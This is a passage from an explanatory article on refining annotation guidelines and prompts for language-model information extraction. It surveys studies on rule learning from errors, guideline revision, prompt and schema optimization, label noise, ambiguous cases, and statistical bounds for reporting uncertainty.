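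The financial scores are imprecise, though. Goyal and colleagues used 100 texts from FiNER-139, which averages 0.3 marked spans per text, so each score is based on about 30 reference spans. The effect of definitions is far too large to be due to chance, but the small drop after adding examples could be.

Other comparisons show a similar pattern. In Fonseca and Cohen's classification study, removing definitions lowered accuracy by 8.2 points when models classified kinds of capital, but by only 3.7 points when they classified parts of a scientific paper, such as methods and results. Models have probably seen those parts labelled many times. In extraction, the full guidelines raised GPT-5's F1 by 0.27 on NCBI Disease, which has four fine-grained categories, but by only 0.05 on BC5CDR, which just separates chemicals from diseases.

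On Synth PII Fin, every model did worse with definitions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the definitions conflicted with what the models already knew about names, addresses and account numbers. The definitions may also have described the data badly. Most of the datasets supplied only label names, so a language model wrote the definitions and the researchers checked them against the documentation. A definition written this way can be plausible but exclude something that the reference labels include.

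A definition can help even when a label is an everyday word. Without guidelines, the model behind GoLLIE scored zero on "Trailer" in a set of queries about films. When the prompt explained that a trailer is a short promotional video, GoLLIE scored 76.4.

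## Can missing rules be learned from a model's mistakes?

Few guideline authors can list a project's conventions from memory, but a small set of reference labels can help find them. Where a model's answer differs from the label, the instructions may lack a rule, and another model call can try to write it. Projects with human annotators already do something similar. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* argues that if new annotators need training, the written guidelines are deficient and should include whatever people learn in that training.

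### One rule per error

The system that Pang and colleagues built in 2023, which they call guideline learning, starts with an empty list of rules. It goes through a set of labelled examples several times, five for the company notices and three for the relations. Each pass has four steps:

1. The system describes an example in general terms and retrieves up to three stored rules with similar wording.
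2. gpt-3.5-turbo reads the example and the retrieved rules, gives an answer, and names the rule it used, if any.
3. The system compares the answer with the reference label. If they differ, it joins the general description to the correct label, which makes a new rule.
4. At the end of the pass, the system adds the new rules to the list and deletes rules with a poor record.

On new text, the system carries out only the first two steps.

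The general description matters because a search for similar text can find the wrong precedent. In an example from Pang and colleagues, a new notice reports that Xinguang Investment actively reduced its holding by 300,000 shares. The list contains two earlier cases. In the first, Xinguang Investment passively reduced its holding by 300,000 shares, which did not count as a share-reduction event. In the second, Jinying Technology actively reduced its holding by 200,000 shares, which did. The search would favour the first case because it has the same company and number as the new notice, and the model might then wrongly decide that the notice does not describe a share-reduction event. Removing names, dates and numbers turns the new notice into "One company actively reduced its shareholdings of another company", which matches the second case.

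A general description can also lose an important detail, as may have happened in this example. Under one of the rules in Pang and colleagues' own prompt, a lender's sale of shares after the holder defaults counts as a reduction, and the notice behind that rule uses the term "passive reduction" for the sale. A rule that excludes all passive reductions would therefore be wrong.

To decide which rules to delete, the system computes

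score(r) = (N_hit − N_wrong) / N_retrieved

N_retrieved is the number of examples for which the system retrieved rule r. N_hit and N_wrong count the examples where the model reported using the rule and answered correctly or wrongly. Suppose the system retrieves a rule 20 times and the model reports using it eight times, with six correct answers. The score is (6 − 2) / 20 = 0.2. With only three correct answers, the score would be (3 − 5) / 20 = −0.1, and the system would delete the rule because the cut-off for the company notices was zero. With that cut-off, only the sign of the score matters, so the number of retrievals doesn't affect which rules the system keeps. The system also keeps any rule that the model never reports using, because its score is zero.

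The gains were modest. With 500 labelled sentences, F1 on the SemEval relations rose from 62.7 to 66.9, while the best trained model scored 91.3. Nearly all the improvement came from the rules, since the same procedure with an empty list of rules scored 63.0. On four types of company event, with 50 labelled documents per type, F1 rose by 1.2 to 4.1 points. Pang and colleagues had chosen the examples on which the model was least certain. The method worked with few labels, whereas a conventional model trained on the 192 labelled company documents had very low F1 scores on all four event types.

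Pang and colleagues read a sample of the learned rules and judged more than 90% of them precise and unambiguous, but a precise rule can still be too narrow. One of the helpful rules assigns Entity-Destination when something "was put inside the upper part of the rock". This fits the official preference for motion verbs, but a search is unlikely to retrieve the rule for a sentence about shipments that have arrived into the stock. Other rules were too broad. From a sentence about tomato soup, the system derived the rule that two food words in a row indicate Entity-Origin, which would also cover "pizza topping", where the topping is part of the pizza.

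### Revising a guideline from ten abstracts

Kim and colleagues start from a complete human guideline and have a model revise it. They cite a 2025 case study by Bibal and colleagues, in which language models helped identify problems in guidelines and propose changes. Kim and colleagues' system labels ten abstracts under the current guideline, compares the results with the reference labels, and groups the errors by the model's label and the reference label. It then works on the largest group.

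A model compares these errors with similar cases it got right and explains how they differ. It turns the explanation into one general rule with an "if", a "then" and an "except", and inserts it into the guideline. The system labels the ten abstracts again and repeats the process until F1 reaches 0.9. It also stops if a revision doesn't raise the score, and discards that revision.

On NCBI Disease, the largest group was the seven missed disease classes described earlier, such as "short stature", which GPT-5 seemed to take for mere symptoms. The rule that the model wrote for them was, in short:

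- If a clinical condition appears as an item in a list of features,
- then mark it and every other item in the list as a disease class, using the shortest sufficient span,
- except when it only modifies another noun, such as "gene", or is a general term for a process.

The guideline's final wording was more specific. It named phrases that typically introduce such lists, including "patients with" and "characterized by". It also excluded general words such as "symptoms", and phrases such as "breast and ovarian cancer", which already had their own rule.

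After this revision, only one of the seven errors remained, but GPT-5 also began to mark "copper accumulation". The phrase follows "characterized by", one of the introductory phrases in the new rule. However, the rule covers lists of conditions, and the list after "copper accumulation in" is of organs, so GPT-5 may have misapplied the rule. This is separate from the doubt, described earlier, about whether copper accumulation is a process.

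GPT-5's five confusions of SpecificDisease with Modifier also disappeared in the same round. The new rule was not meant to change those labels, and it included a note contrasting "ALPS" with "ALPS phenotype" to make that clear. GPT-5 may have learned the difference from that note.

Kim and colleagues then tested the revised guidelines on 100 other abstracts from each of three datasets. BioRED, the third, covers six entity types, including genes and chemicals. The last column gives the probability, from a one-sided test, of a gain at least this large if revision had no effect.

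| Dataset and model | Bare prompt | With guidelines | After revision | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease, GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.076 |
| NCBI Disease, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.041 |
| NCBI Disease, DeepSeek | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.322 |
| BC5CDR, GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.120 |
| BC5CDR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.035 |
| BC5CDR, DeepSeek | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.241 |
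| BioRED, GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 | <0.001 |
| BioRED, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.041 |
| BioRED, DeepSeek | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.281 |

The original guidelines helped much more than the revisions in every case except GPT-5 on BioRED. Four of the nine gains from revision are significant at the 5% level. A two-sided test, which also allows for possible harm from revision, would roughly double the p-values and leave only GPT-5 on BioRED below 5%. But all nine scores rose, which would happen once in 512 times if revision had no effect and the comparisons were independent. They aren't independent, because the three models labelled the same abstracts, but a small real benefit still seems likely.

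The tests estimate how the result might change with different test abstracts, but not with a different ten abstracts for writing the rules. Another ten could have led to different, perhaps worse, rules.

Kim and colleagues also compared each model with a version that reasons less: GPT-5 at low effort, Gemini with its smallest thinking budget, and DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. With the original guidelines in the prompt, more reasoning raised F1 in all nine comparisons, by 0.09 on average. The gain ranged from 0.01 for Gemini on BioRED to 0.26 for DeepSeek on NCBI Disease. But more reasoning also helped with the bare prompt, in seven of nine comparisons and by about 0.06 on average. Only about 0.03 of the gain therefore seems specific to applying guidelines. Kim and colleagues tried revision only with the versions that reason more, so the comparison doesn't show whether writing good rules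 requires reasoning.

Small models didn't reliably benefit. In a pilot, Llama 3 8B scored 0.10 with the bare prompt, 0.07 with the guidelines and 0.05 after revision. The process was cheap for the larger models. Kim and colleagues estimate that GPT-5's two rounds on BioRED cost about $4 and took 28 minutes.

### Many small rules or one document?

A list of small rules keeps the prompt short, because the model sees only the few that the search retrieves. Deleting a bad rule also leaves the others unchanged. But the rules can contradict one another. Pang and colleagues quote one rule that counts shares sold through the trading system as a reduction. They quote another, which came from a labelling error, that excludes outstanding shares sold through centralized bidding, which is a way of selling through the trading system. The model's answer may depend on which of these rules the search retrieves.

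A model that revises a whole guideline can see the existing rules and write exceptions that refer to them, as it did for "breast and ovarian cancer". But it may lose content each time it rewrites the text. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case from a test in which a model operates everyday apps. When the model's accumulated notes had reached 18,282 tokens, its accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, it rewrote the notes in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had reached without notes. Kim and colleagues guard against this by telling the model to output the full guideline without omissions or summaries.

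Zhang and colleagues keep separate notes instead, each with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or did harm. A model proposes additions, and an ordinary program merges them into the collection and removes near-duplicates. The collection resembles Pang and colleagues' list, but the prompt contains many notes, and the model has to pick out the ones that apply.

The test used DeepSeek-V3.1 on FiNER, the dataset with 139 types of financial figure. MIPROv2 and GEPA are general prompt optimizers. MIPROv2 searches for a good combination of instructions and demonstrations, and GEPA has a model reflect on errors and rewrite the prompt.

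| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 70.7% |
| Many labelled examples | 72.3% |
| MIPROv2 | 72.4% |
| GEPA | 73.5% |
| Separate notes, with reference labels | 78.3% |
| Separate notes, without reference labels | 71.1% |

The notes raised accuracy by 7.6 points with labels and by almost nothing without them. When the model updated its notes while working through the test set without labels, accuracy fell to 67.3%, below the original prompt's score. In the app test, a program either runs or fails, so a model can learn something from its mistakes without labels. Extraction errors give no such signal, because a financial figure labeled with the wrong type looks as well-formed as one labeled correctly.

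FiNER probably suits separate notes well, because a note about one of its 139 types can often stand alone. Notes about the border between Employment and Membership are harder to separate, because changing one definition affects the other. The comparison with GEPA also doesn't isolate the effect of how the notes are stored, since GEPA tends to produce much shorter prompts. The best length seems to vary a lot. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) has a model learn how to build its own context, and the resulting contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task.

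Whichever form the rules take, they need a clear scope. *RIZZ* (2026), a method for agents that face a changing stream of tasks, keeps separate collections of rules because a rule that helps with one family of tasks may harm another. In extraction, likewise, a learned rule to mark pronouns as persons would help on ACE05 but hurt on CoNLL03.

### Optimizing the whole prompt

General prompt optimizers can make much larger gains when the starting prompt works badly. *Revisiting Prompt Optimization with Large Reasoning Models* (Srivastava and Yao, 2025) started from human-written guidelines for ten event types in ACE05. One model extracted events, and a second read its errors, suggested changes, and rewrote the task instruction and event definitions. A tree search chose which versions to develop further, based on their scores on 100 development examples. This optimizer could write new rules,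 unlike the ones described earlier that choose which requirements to state.

On 250 test examples, DeepSeek-R1's F1 for event arguments (the people, places and other participants in an event) rose from 16.0 to 43.8. The scores of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1 also more than doubled, to between 35 and 39. More labelled examples helped more than a longer search. When DeepSeek-R1 optimized its own prompt, its development score after one round was 24.7 with 15 training examples and 40.0 with 120. Searching five levels deep with 120 examples raised the score only to 44.3, and most models' scores levelled off or declined slightly after peaking.

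Many of the new rules specified exactly which words to mark. The model had to drop articles and possessives, so that "my uncle" became "uncle", and mark "bankruptcy" instead of "file for bankruptcy". Such rules apply to almost every sentence and may account for much of the gain, since under strict scoring a model that always includes the article gets no credit for otherwise correct arguments. The result is therefore encouraging for common conventions but less informative about rare edge cases.

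DeepSeek-R1 also identified errors that didn't call for a new rule. In one case, the model had omitted "his", which referred to Yasser Arafat, as an argument of an attack. DeepSeek-R1 attributed the error to a failure to work out whom "his" referred to, and left the definition unchanged because the guideline already covered pronouns. On average, it edited 6.7 of the ten event definitions, while o1 edited 9.8. This selective editing seems useful, because DeepSeek-R1's own prompts also gave it the best results.

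Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Goldsmith*, use only 15 expert-labelled examples. A model, GPT-5.5 in their experiments, reads the worst errors and proposes a new definition, which has to express general criteria and may not copy the examples. The system accepts the new definition only if it lowers the measured error on the 15 examples. For the boundaries of entities, the error is

L = (α_miss × FN + α_extra × FP) / (α_miss + α_extra)

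where FN is the share of reference spans the model missed and FP is the share of its own spans that match no reference span. In the opening example about diseases, the annotators marked five mentions, and the model returned four, three of them exactly right. FN is therefore 2/5 and FP is 1/4. With equal weights, the error is 0.325. If the author considers a missed disease twice as bad as an extra one, it is 0.35. F1 doesn't include this preference, so optimizing F1 could lead to a definition that misses too much for the author's purpose.

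Li and colleagues report that Goldsmith did better than several other optimizers given the same 15 examples, in tests covering entities, relations between given pairs, and event arguments. One of those optimizers, OPRO, receives earlier definitions and their scores but not the errors themselves, so the result suggests that access to the errors helps.

A bad rule can still pass a test on 15 examples. Suppose a new rule corrects one example but breaks 5% of the cases the model currently gets right. If the model gets the other 14 right, there is a 49% chance (0.95^14) that the rule breaks none of them and the system accepts it.

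Claims that an optimizer improved a prompt also need a baseline. In *U4RASD at KnowledgeGraphEval-2026* (2026), a study of Arabic relation extraction, the best prompt from the optimizer GEPA reached an F1 of 0.60 on 196 validation examples. The researchers had not recorded the original prompt's score on those examples, so they rightly claim no improvement.

### Rewriting the schema

Much commercial extraction has no guideline document, only a schema with field names such as "price". *PARSE* (Shrimal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to rewrite the schema. The model adds descriptions, reorganises fields and sets format rules, and a generated program converts the results back to the original format. For example, "price" might become "newPriceValue", with a note to leave out the currency symbol. A second component checks each output for missing fields, values that don't appear in the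 text and broken format rules, and prompts the model to try again if it finds any.

The reported gain of 64.7 points on SWDE, a dataset of web pages, matches the rise in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy from 24.5% to 89.2% when Shrimal and colleagues added the output checks and kept the original schema. It therefore doesn't measure the effect of rewriting the schema. Rewriting the schema without the checks raised that model's accuracy to 31.4%. Across five models and three datasets, rewriting added between 0.8 and 7.8 points without the checks and between 0.2 and 4.4 with them.

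The improvements are consistent, but they don't all come from adding missing rules. More than half of the changes reorganised the fields, and about a third improved descriptions. The system also tests each schema on examples generated by a model. The model writes the examples and their expected answers from the current schema and a few real cases, so it has to guess wherever these leave a question open. Accuracy usually peaked after five or six rounds and then fell, which Shrimal and colleagues attribute to overfitting, meaning that the schema had become too closely adapted to the examples used to improve it.

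One of their examples shows how a format rule can fit the data by accident. For the title "2010 Subaru Legacy 2.5 i 4dr Sedan", the correct model name is "2010 Subaru Legacy", but with the original schema the model copied the whole title. The rewritten schema specifies year, make and model, and adds a pattern that allows a year followed by letters, digits, spaces and a few symbols. The pattern rejects the full title only because "2.5" contains a full stop. It would accept "2010 Subaru Legacy Sedan", which is too long, and reject "2021 Volkswagen ID.4", which is correct.

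### Conventions, accidents and label errors

All of these methods treat the reference label as correct. If the label is wrong, the model's answer may be right, and the system will write a rule that teaches the model the mistake. Pang and colleagues tested this by learning rules from the company notices' noisy automatic labels instead of handmade ones. The share of accurate rules fell by 17.2 points. Deleting rules with negative scores recovered only 3.3 points.

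The weak recovery is understandable because the system computes the scores from the same labels. If a wrong label produces a wrong rule, the system will probably retrieve that rule for the same example on the next pass. The model will then follow it and give an answer that matches the wrong label, which counts as a hit for the rule. The rule will survive unless it causes errors on other examples.

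Isolated label errors should do less damage to methods that look for a pattern across many errors. A random slip rarely repeats, so it is unlikely to form the largest group in Kim and colleagues' procedure. Srivastava and Yao attribute some of the errors left after optimization to label noise, which suggests that their optimizer hadn't turned all the noise into rules.

With only ten abstracts, though, a pattern can rest on very little evidence. Three of the seven errors behind the disease-list rule came from a single sentence about microcephaly. The rule's examples, including anemia, an enlarged spleen and a rash, are typical of ALPS, the disorder in the accompanying note, and may well come from one abstract. The seven errors could therefore reflect the habits of whoever annotated two or three documents. Kim and colleagues suggest testing larger samples.

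Kim and colleagues' target of 0.9 also calls for some caution. They chose it only as a stopping point, but it is higher than human agreement on NCBI Disease, which is about 87.5%. A guideline that gets a model to match one set of labels better than trained people match each other probably includes some accidental quirks of those labels as well as the annotation conventions.

Testing on new documents from the same dataset can expose rules that fit only the training examples, but not a mistake that the annotators made consistently. Better test labels can help. When Pang and colleagues relabelled their share-reduction test documents by hand, the learned rules still raised F1, from 75.3 with an empty list to 77.4. For that event type, at least, the rules reflected more than noise in the automatic labels. But they were learned from hand-labelled examples, so the result doesn't show that rules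 learned from noisy labels would also raise F1 on hand-labelled documents.

The labels alone don't show whether a pattern is an arbitrary convention or a consistent labeling mistake. "Leave out the article" and "skip diseases in a list of features" would both appear as regular differences between the model's answers and the reference labels, whether or not anyone intended them. Whoever wrote the task has to decide which rules to keep. Learned rules at least make that decision possible because a person can read them, whereas a model trained on the same labels would pick up the patterns without stating them. For example, anyone who read the rule about two food words in a row would probably delete it.

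## What should be done with cases the instructions still leave open?

A Slovak court found that a man had driven at 22:05 after drinking. A breath test at 22:08 showed 1.27 mg/l of alcohol, and a second at 22:42 showed 1.09. If a table of such cases has one column for the alcohol level, which number goes in it?

Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026) use this judgment in *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* to show that one passage can contain several measurements. Both measurements are clear in the text, and legal or medical knowledge can't settle which one to record. A study of how drunk people are when they drive would probably use the first, which is closer to the time of driving. A study of how police carry out tests would use both.

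### Wording or purpose?

Other open cases already have an answer that the instructions leave out. *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation* describes a prompt for breast cancer records that was developed over two days in October 2024. One of its rules is that a score of 2+ for HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment, is inconclusive until a second test confirms it. Any breast pathologist could have supplied that rule without knowing what the study was about.

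This suggests sorting open cases by describing each one to someone who knows the subject but not the project. If they can answer, the instructions need another sentence, but if they ask what the data are for, the author has to decide.

Some cases have a usual answer that doesn't suit every purpose. *Leveraging large language models for structured information extraction from pathology reports* (2025) found that different sections of a report often gave conflicting information about the same feature, and that the project's data dictionary didn't specify which section to use. A pathologist would usually trust the microscopic findings over the clinical details, which may record what a doctor suspected beforehand. But a study of how often doctors' suspicions are correct needs both the suspicion and the findings.

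Sometimes the source text itself is vague. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the protocol for a study of prostate scans, will sort discrepancies into source ambiguity, annotator error and extraction error. It assumes that source ambiguity limits accuracy however the prompt is revised. That is reasonable when a report is unclear, but the scheme has no category for unclear instructions, so the two breath tests would have to go under one of three causes that don't fit them.

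An author can often postpone a decision by extracting more detail. Knap and colleagues let an attribute have several values, so a table can hold both readings with their times, and a researcher can choose between them later. But the model can get each extra field wrong, and someone has to decide which details are worth keeping. Attempted bribery appeared in only one of their 200 passages on drunk driving (0.5%). Most studies could drop that field, but a study of corruption would need it.

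### Arguments about kidney reports

Hein (2025), in *Clinical NLP as a Socratic Seminar*, describes how a team at UT Southwestern, a Texas medical centre, made decisions like these. The team used a language model to extract tumor subtypes, procedures, anatomical sites and tissue stain results from kidney cancer pathology reports. They classified every mismatch with the reference labels by its source (the model, the annotation or a gap in the schema) and by whether it mattered clinically, and found four recurring kinds of problem.

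| Problem | Example | What it called for |
|---|---|---|
| Complex reports | Another hospital's "Specimen B" is "Specimen A" in the team's own records | Prompt changes didn't fully solve these |
| Specification issues | How precisely to record the anatomical site | A decision by the team |
| Normalization | "Diffusely" should become "diffuse" | A format rule, which the model applied inconsistently |
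| Medical nuance | "Consistent with" a type of cancer states a diagnosis | An explanation from the pathologist |

Only the specification issues depended mainly on how the data would be used. A comparison of primary tumors with metastases (tumors that have spread) might need only "kidney" or "elsewhere", while a study of where the cancer spreads needs the name of the organ. The team also had to decide whether to call an operation a nephrectomy or a resection when the report used both terms. By contrast, pathologists had settled the meaning of "consistent with" long before the project began.

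In one of Hein's examples, a model was instructed to "focus on the current specimen, not past medical history". It discarded everything in the history section, including facts that affected the interpretation of the current specimen. Hein calls this "malicious compliance", although the model had applied the rule as written. The team had to work out which parts of a patient's history they wanted before they could fix the instruction.

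UT Southwestern reports final accuracy of 99% for tumor type and 97% for whether the cancer had spread. Hein warns against relying on such figures. Under exact-match scoring, "positive, diffusely" instead of "diffuse positive" is as serious an error as "positive" instead of "negative". The team also revised the reference labels several times as their understanding of the task changed. Some of the final agreement therefore comes from changing the labels and the prompt together, and a team with a different purpose might score the same output lower.

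### Which fields need a decision?

After Knap and colleagues revised their instructions for drunk-driving cases, the share of correctly extracted values rose from 52% to 70%. Agreement between human annotators also rose for all seven attributes with fixed categories. The annotators had more practice by the second round, so the new instructions may not account for all of the improvement.

The table gives agreement as Cohen's kappa. The last three columns use the revised instructions and the model gpt-5.6-terra.

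| Attribute | People, first version | People, revised version | Model with itself | Model with GPT-5 | Model with reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance used | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Vehicle type | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Type of road | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Measuring method | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Licence status | −0.03 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
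| Refused testing | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Reason for check | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The two attributes at the bottom probably need different remedies. For the reason police stopped the driver, people agreed moderately well under the revised instructions, but the model hardly matched the reference labels, so it seems to interpret that field differently than they do. For refused testing, people still disagreed, so the instructions probably still leave cases open. For example, the judgment about the Škoda driver also states that he "did not request a blood sample", and annotators could disagree about whether that counts as refusing a test.

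Repeated runs would have been misleading for licence status, where the model agreed with itself at 0.90 but with the reference labels at 0.51. Agreement with GPT-5 was a better guide, since it ranks the seven attributes in the same order as agreement with the reference labels does, except for two swapped pairs of neighbors. Seven attributes is a small sample, but running a second model is an easy way to choose which fields to discuss first.

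It matters which fields get more detailed instructions, because most gain little from them. *EviStreams* (2026), a system that extracts data from medical studies, tested richer field specifications in 51 comparisons across three model families. The richer specifications improved F1 in 40 comparisons, but the median gain was 0.014. But on one form about tests for oral cancer, removing the hints, rules and examples cut Claude's F1 from 0.724 to 0.247.

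### Asking before the run

Sedigin and colleagues' SAGE system sends people questions about gaps in a client's guidelines before any labelling starts. A quality manager reviews the questions, and each answer becomes a new rule that later steps use. The system also sent 28.6% of the rules it extracted from the guidelines to human review.

For one complex document, Sedigin and colleagues report 23 to 31 minutes of human work, including 8 to 12 minutes on ambiguities and gaps. Managers estimated that the whole job would take 1,423 minutes by hand, including 290 to resolve ambiguities. The time saved is probably large even if that estimate is too high.

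But with about nine gaps per document, a typical question would get roughly a minute. That is long enough for the manager to confirm something they already know, but short for deciding what a dataset is for. The figures also don't appear to include time spent waiting for answers from the client, who wrote the guidelines. Sedigin and colleagues didn't test whether the added rules helped annotators or models label better.

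The experts in the tutoring study by He, Zhou and colleagues took longer, at least two and a half minutes per question. They answered without seeing the disputed transcripts, since their answers were meant to provide rules that would cover many cases.

That aim matters a great deal in a large job. In the earlier illustration, 200 kinds of edge case each occurred in one document per thousand, so a corpus of 100,000 documents would contain about 20,000 open cases. At two and a half minutes per answer, resolving them one by one would take more than 800 hours, while answering one question per kind would take about eight.

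Timing is also a problem. A model in a chat can ask a question and wait, but in a batch job, a program submits thousands of documents at once and collects the results later. By the time someone reads a question about one document, the model may have settled the same kind of case differently in 50 others, which would all need another run. The person answering may also change their mind along the way, as participants in the EvalGen study did.

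The practical solution is to collect questions during a pilot, group them by kind and answer them before the main run. But a small pilot would miss most of those 200 kinds, so there must also be a way to report the others during the main run.

### "Unclear" as an answer

One option is to let the model return "unclear" for a field, but this value has to be different from the one for missing information. In the notice about Huang Shengqiu's shares, "none" in the price column means that the text contains no price. "Unclear" would mean that the text contains relevant information but the instructions don't cover how to handle it. If both cases produce an empty cell, nobody can tell them apart afterwards.

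Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, explain why such an option might help. Human annotators ask whether strikes count or how many people make a protest, which forces researchers to decide. A model given only the word "protest" returns a plausible label without flagging the ambiguity. Halterman and Keith suggest that prompts that demand a label may give the model little opportunity to point it out.

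Whether models would use "unclear" well in extraction seems largely untested, and there are reasons to doubt that they would. The models in Casanova and colleagues' study were about equally confident with the right definition and the wrong one. Nothing would prompt a model to flag a kind of case it always handles the same way, or a phrase it never identified as a candidate for marking.

People don't use such a label consistently either. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), clinicians checked items that a model had extracted from hospital discharge summaries. They could mark an item "Ambiguous", for instance when a doctor's shorthand had several valid readings. The study counts "Approve" and "Ambiguous" as the same answer when measuring agreement, because reviewers differ in how readily they use the "Ambiguous" label.

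"Unclear" therefore needs its own definition, or it will become another vague leftover class. A prompt could reserve it for cases where two answers fit the instructions, and require the model to name both. Reviewers could then group the output by pair, read every case of "Content-Container or Entity-Destination" together, and settle them with one rule.

Reviewers also work faster when they don't have to search for the evidence. *From archive to resource* (2026) describes workflows at the drug companies Bayer and Roche in which the model returns each value with the exact supporting text, page number and section. Curators checked the values, refined the instructions with domain experts and ran the extraction again until they had validated every item in the test reports.

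Reviewing only flagged records can't show how many open cases the flags missed. Suppose a model correctly marks 2,000 of 100,000 records as unclear. Reviewers also read 300 of the other records at random and find six open cases. At that 2% rate, the 98,000 unflagged records would contain about 1,960 open cases, so the model would have flagged only about half of the total.

### When nobody notices the gap

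Halterman and Keith compared four real codebooks for protest events. ACE, the extraction dataset, includes riots in its event type for demonstrations. ACLED, a database of political violence and protest, excludes events where the protesters are violent. Both definitions are reasonable, but a report of angry youths smashing shop windows could count as a protest in ACE and not in ACLED.

A definition that doesn't mention violence is a different matter. Halterman and Keith simulated what it does to a later analysis. They generated 10,000 artificial documents with the equation

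Y = −2 + D − 5V + X + noise

Here Y is an outcome such as later vote share, D is 1 for a peaceful protest, V is 1 for a violent event, and X is a background factor. A peaceful protest raises Y by 1, and a violent event lowers it by 5. The complete codebook counts only peaceful protests. The incomplete one doesn't mention violence, and everyone who uses it counts violent events as protests too.

The simulated experts label 1,000 documents and never misapply their codebook. The simulated model labels all 10,000 and makes random errors. A statistical correction then uses the expert labels to remove the effect of those errors. For a simple share, such a correction works like this:

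corrected share = model's share in the corpus − (model's share in the sample − experts' share in the sample)

In this simulation, about 14.4% of documents describe peaceful protests and 5% describe violent events. If the model uses the incomplete codebook and gets 10% of its labels wrong, it will label about 25.6% of the documents as protests. Experts using the same codebook find 19.4%. The correction removes the model's random errors and brings its estimate to 19.4%, but the true share is 14.4%.

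Halterman and Keith applied a similar correction to the estimated effect of protests on Y. Over 250 simulations, a more accurate model made the estimates more precise. With the incomplete codebook, though, they stayed biased however accurate the model was. The size of the bias follows from the equation. About 74.3% of the documents labelled as protests are peaceful and 25.7% are violent, so the estimated effect is roughly

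0.743 × 1 + 0.257 × (−5) = −0.54

The true effect is +1, so a researcher would conclude that peaceful protests backfire.

The reversal depends on strong assumptions. In the simulation, a violent event has five times the effect of a peaceful protest, in the opposite direction, and the incomplete codebook counts every violent event as a protest, even those that fail the other criteria. If it counted only violent events that met the other criteria, the estimate would be about 0.95. By the same equations, even the complete codebook would give about 1.29 instead of 1, because the violent events would then lower the average of the comparison group, although Halterman and Keith report no bias in that case. The simulation shows that a gap can bias an estimate even with an accurate model and a statistical correction, but the bias from a real gap could be much smaller.

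Halterman and Keith propose two tests of whether a codebook is complete enough. It should cover every aspect that experts in the field consider relevant, and two experts working from it alone should agree almost perfectly. The simulated experts all fill the gap in the same way, so they would pass the second test with the incomplete codebook, and only the first test could reveal the problem.

A separate column for violence would also have solved it. Let A be the overly broad protest label, which is 1 for peaceful protests and violent events alike. No document is both, so D = A − V, and the equation becomes

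Y = −2 + A − 6V + X + noise

The effect of A is now exactly 1. A researcher who had extracted violence as its own field could recover the right answer without relabelling the protests.

### Reporting a range

For cases that remain open after all this, Nakamura and colleagues recommend carrying the uncertainty into the results. Suppose 100 texts include 30 clear positives, 60 clear negatives and 10 that could reasonably go either way. The share of positives is 0.30 if all ten are negative and 0.40 if all ten are positive, so the true share lies in that range whatever the author eventually decides.

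Nakamura and colleagues call these limits ambiguity-aware bounds. With Aᵢ equal to 1 for an ambiguous text and 0 otherwise, and Yᵢ as the label, they are

lower = (1/N) Σ (1 − Aᵢ) Yᵢ

upper = lower + (1/N) Σ Aᵢ

The width of the range is the share of ambiguous texts. The basic version assumes that the labels on the other texts are correct and that reviewers have found every ambiguous one. If five of the 30 "clear" positives were ambiguous, the range should have started at 0.25. Nakamura and colleagues therefore advise calling a text ambiguous whenever another label is defensible. In the protest simulation, nobody would have marked the violent events as ambiguous, so both bounds would have been the same wrong number.

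Researchers can calculate the bounds without reading the whole corpus. They can use disagreement among several models as a rough measure of ambiguity and correct it with a random sample that people have checked. If the measure averages 8% across the corpus, but the human checks show that it is three percentage points too low on the sample, the corrected estimate is 11%. They can also use the sample to correct the labels on clear texts.

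Nakamura and colleagues tried this on 4,525 passages from United Nations speeches, asking whether each one presents climate change as a security threat. They judged 24 of 200 randomly chosen passages ambiguous, even with a codebook written for the purpose. The original study had asked which countries use such language, and an estimated difference between groups of countries can change sign depending on how one labels the ambiguous passages. A standard correction that assumes one right label per passage gave a much narrower range, which hid this problem.

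Bounds can easily be too wide to be useful, especially for comparisons. Suppose one year has 30 clear positives and 10 ambiguous texts out of 100, and the next year has 36 and 10. The change in the share of positives could be anything from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 16.

To reach those extremes, a researcher would have to count the ambiguous texts in one year and exclude them in the other. If the texts are all of the same kind, no sensible rule would do that. The rise is 6 points whether the texts are counted in both years or excluded from both. A researcher can therefore often narrow the range by grouping the ambiguous texts by kind and repeating the analysis under each possible rule.

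The climate speeches contain at least two such groups. Some passages call climate change a threat to human survival but don't mention the Security Council, and others list climate change and war side by side without connecting them. Each group can be either counted or excluded, which gives four versions of the analysis. If all four produce the same result, the researcher can leave the question open. Otherwise, the researcher has to choose a definition, defend it and publish the other results too.
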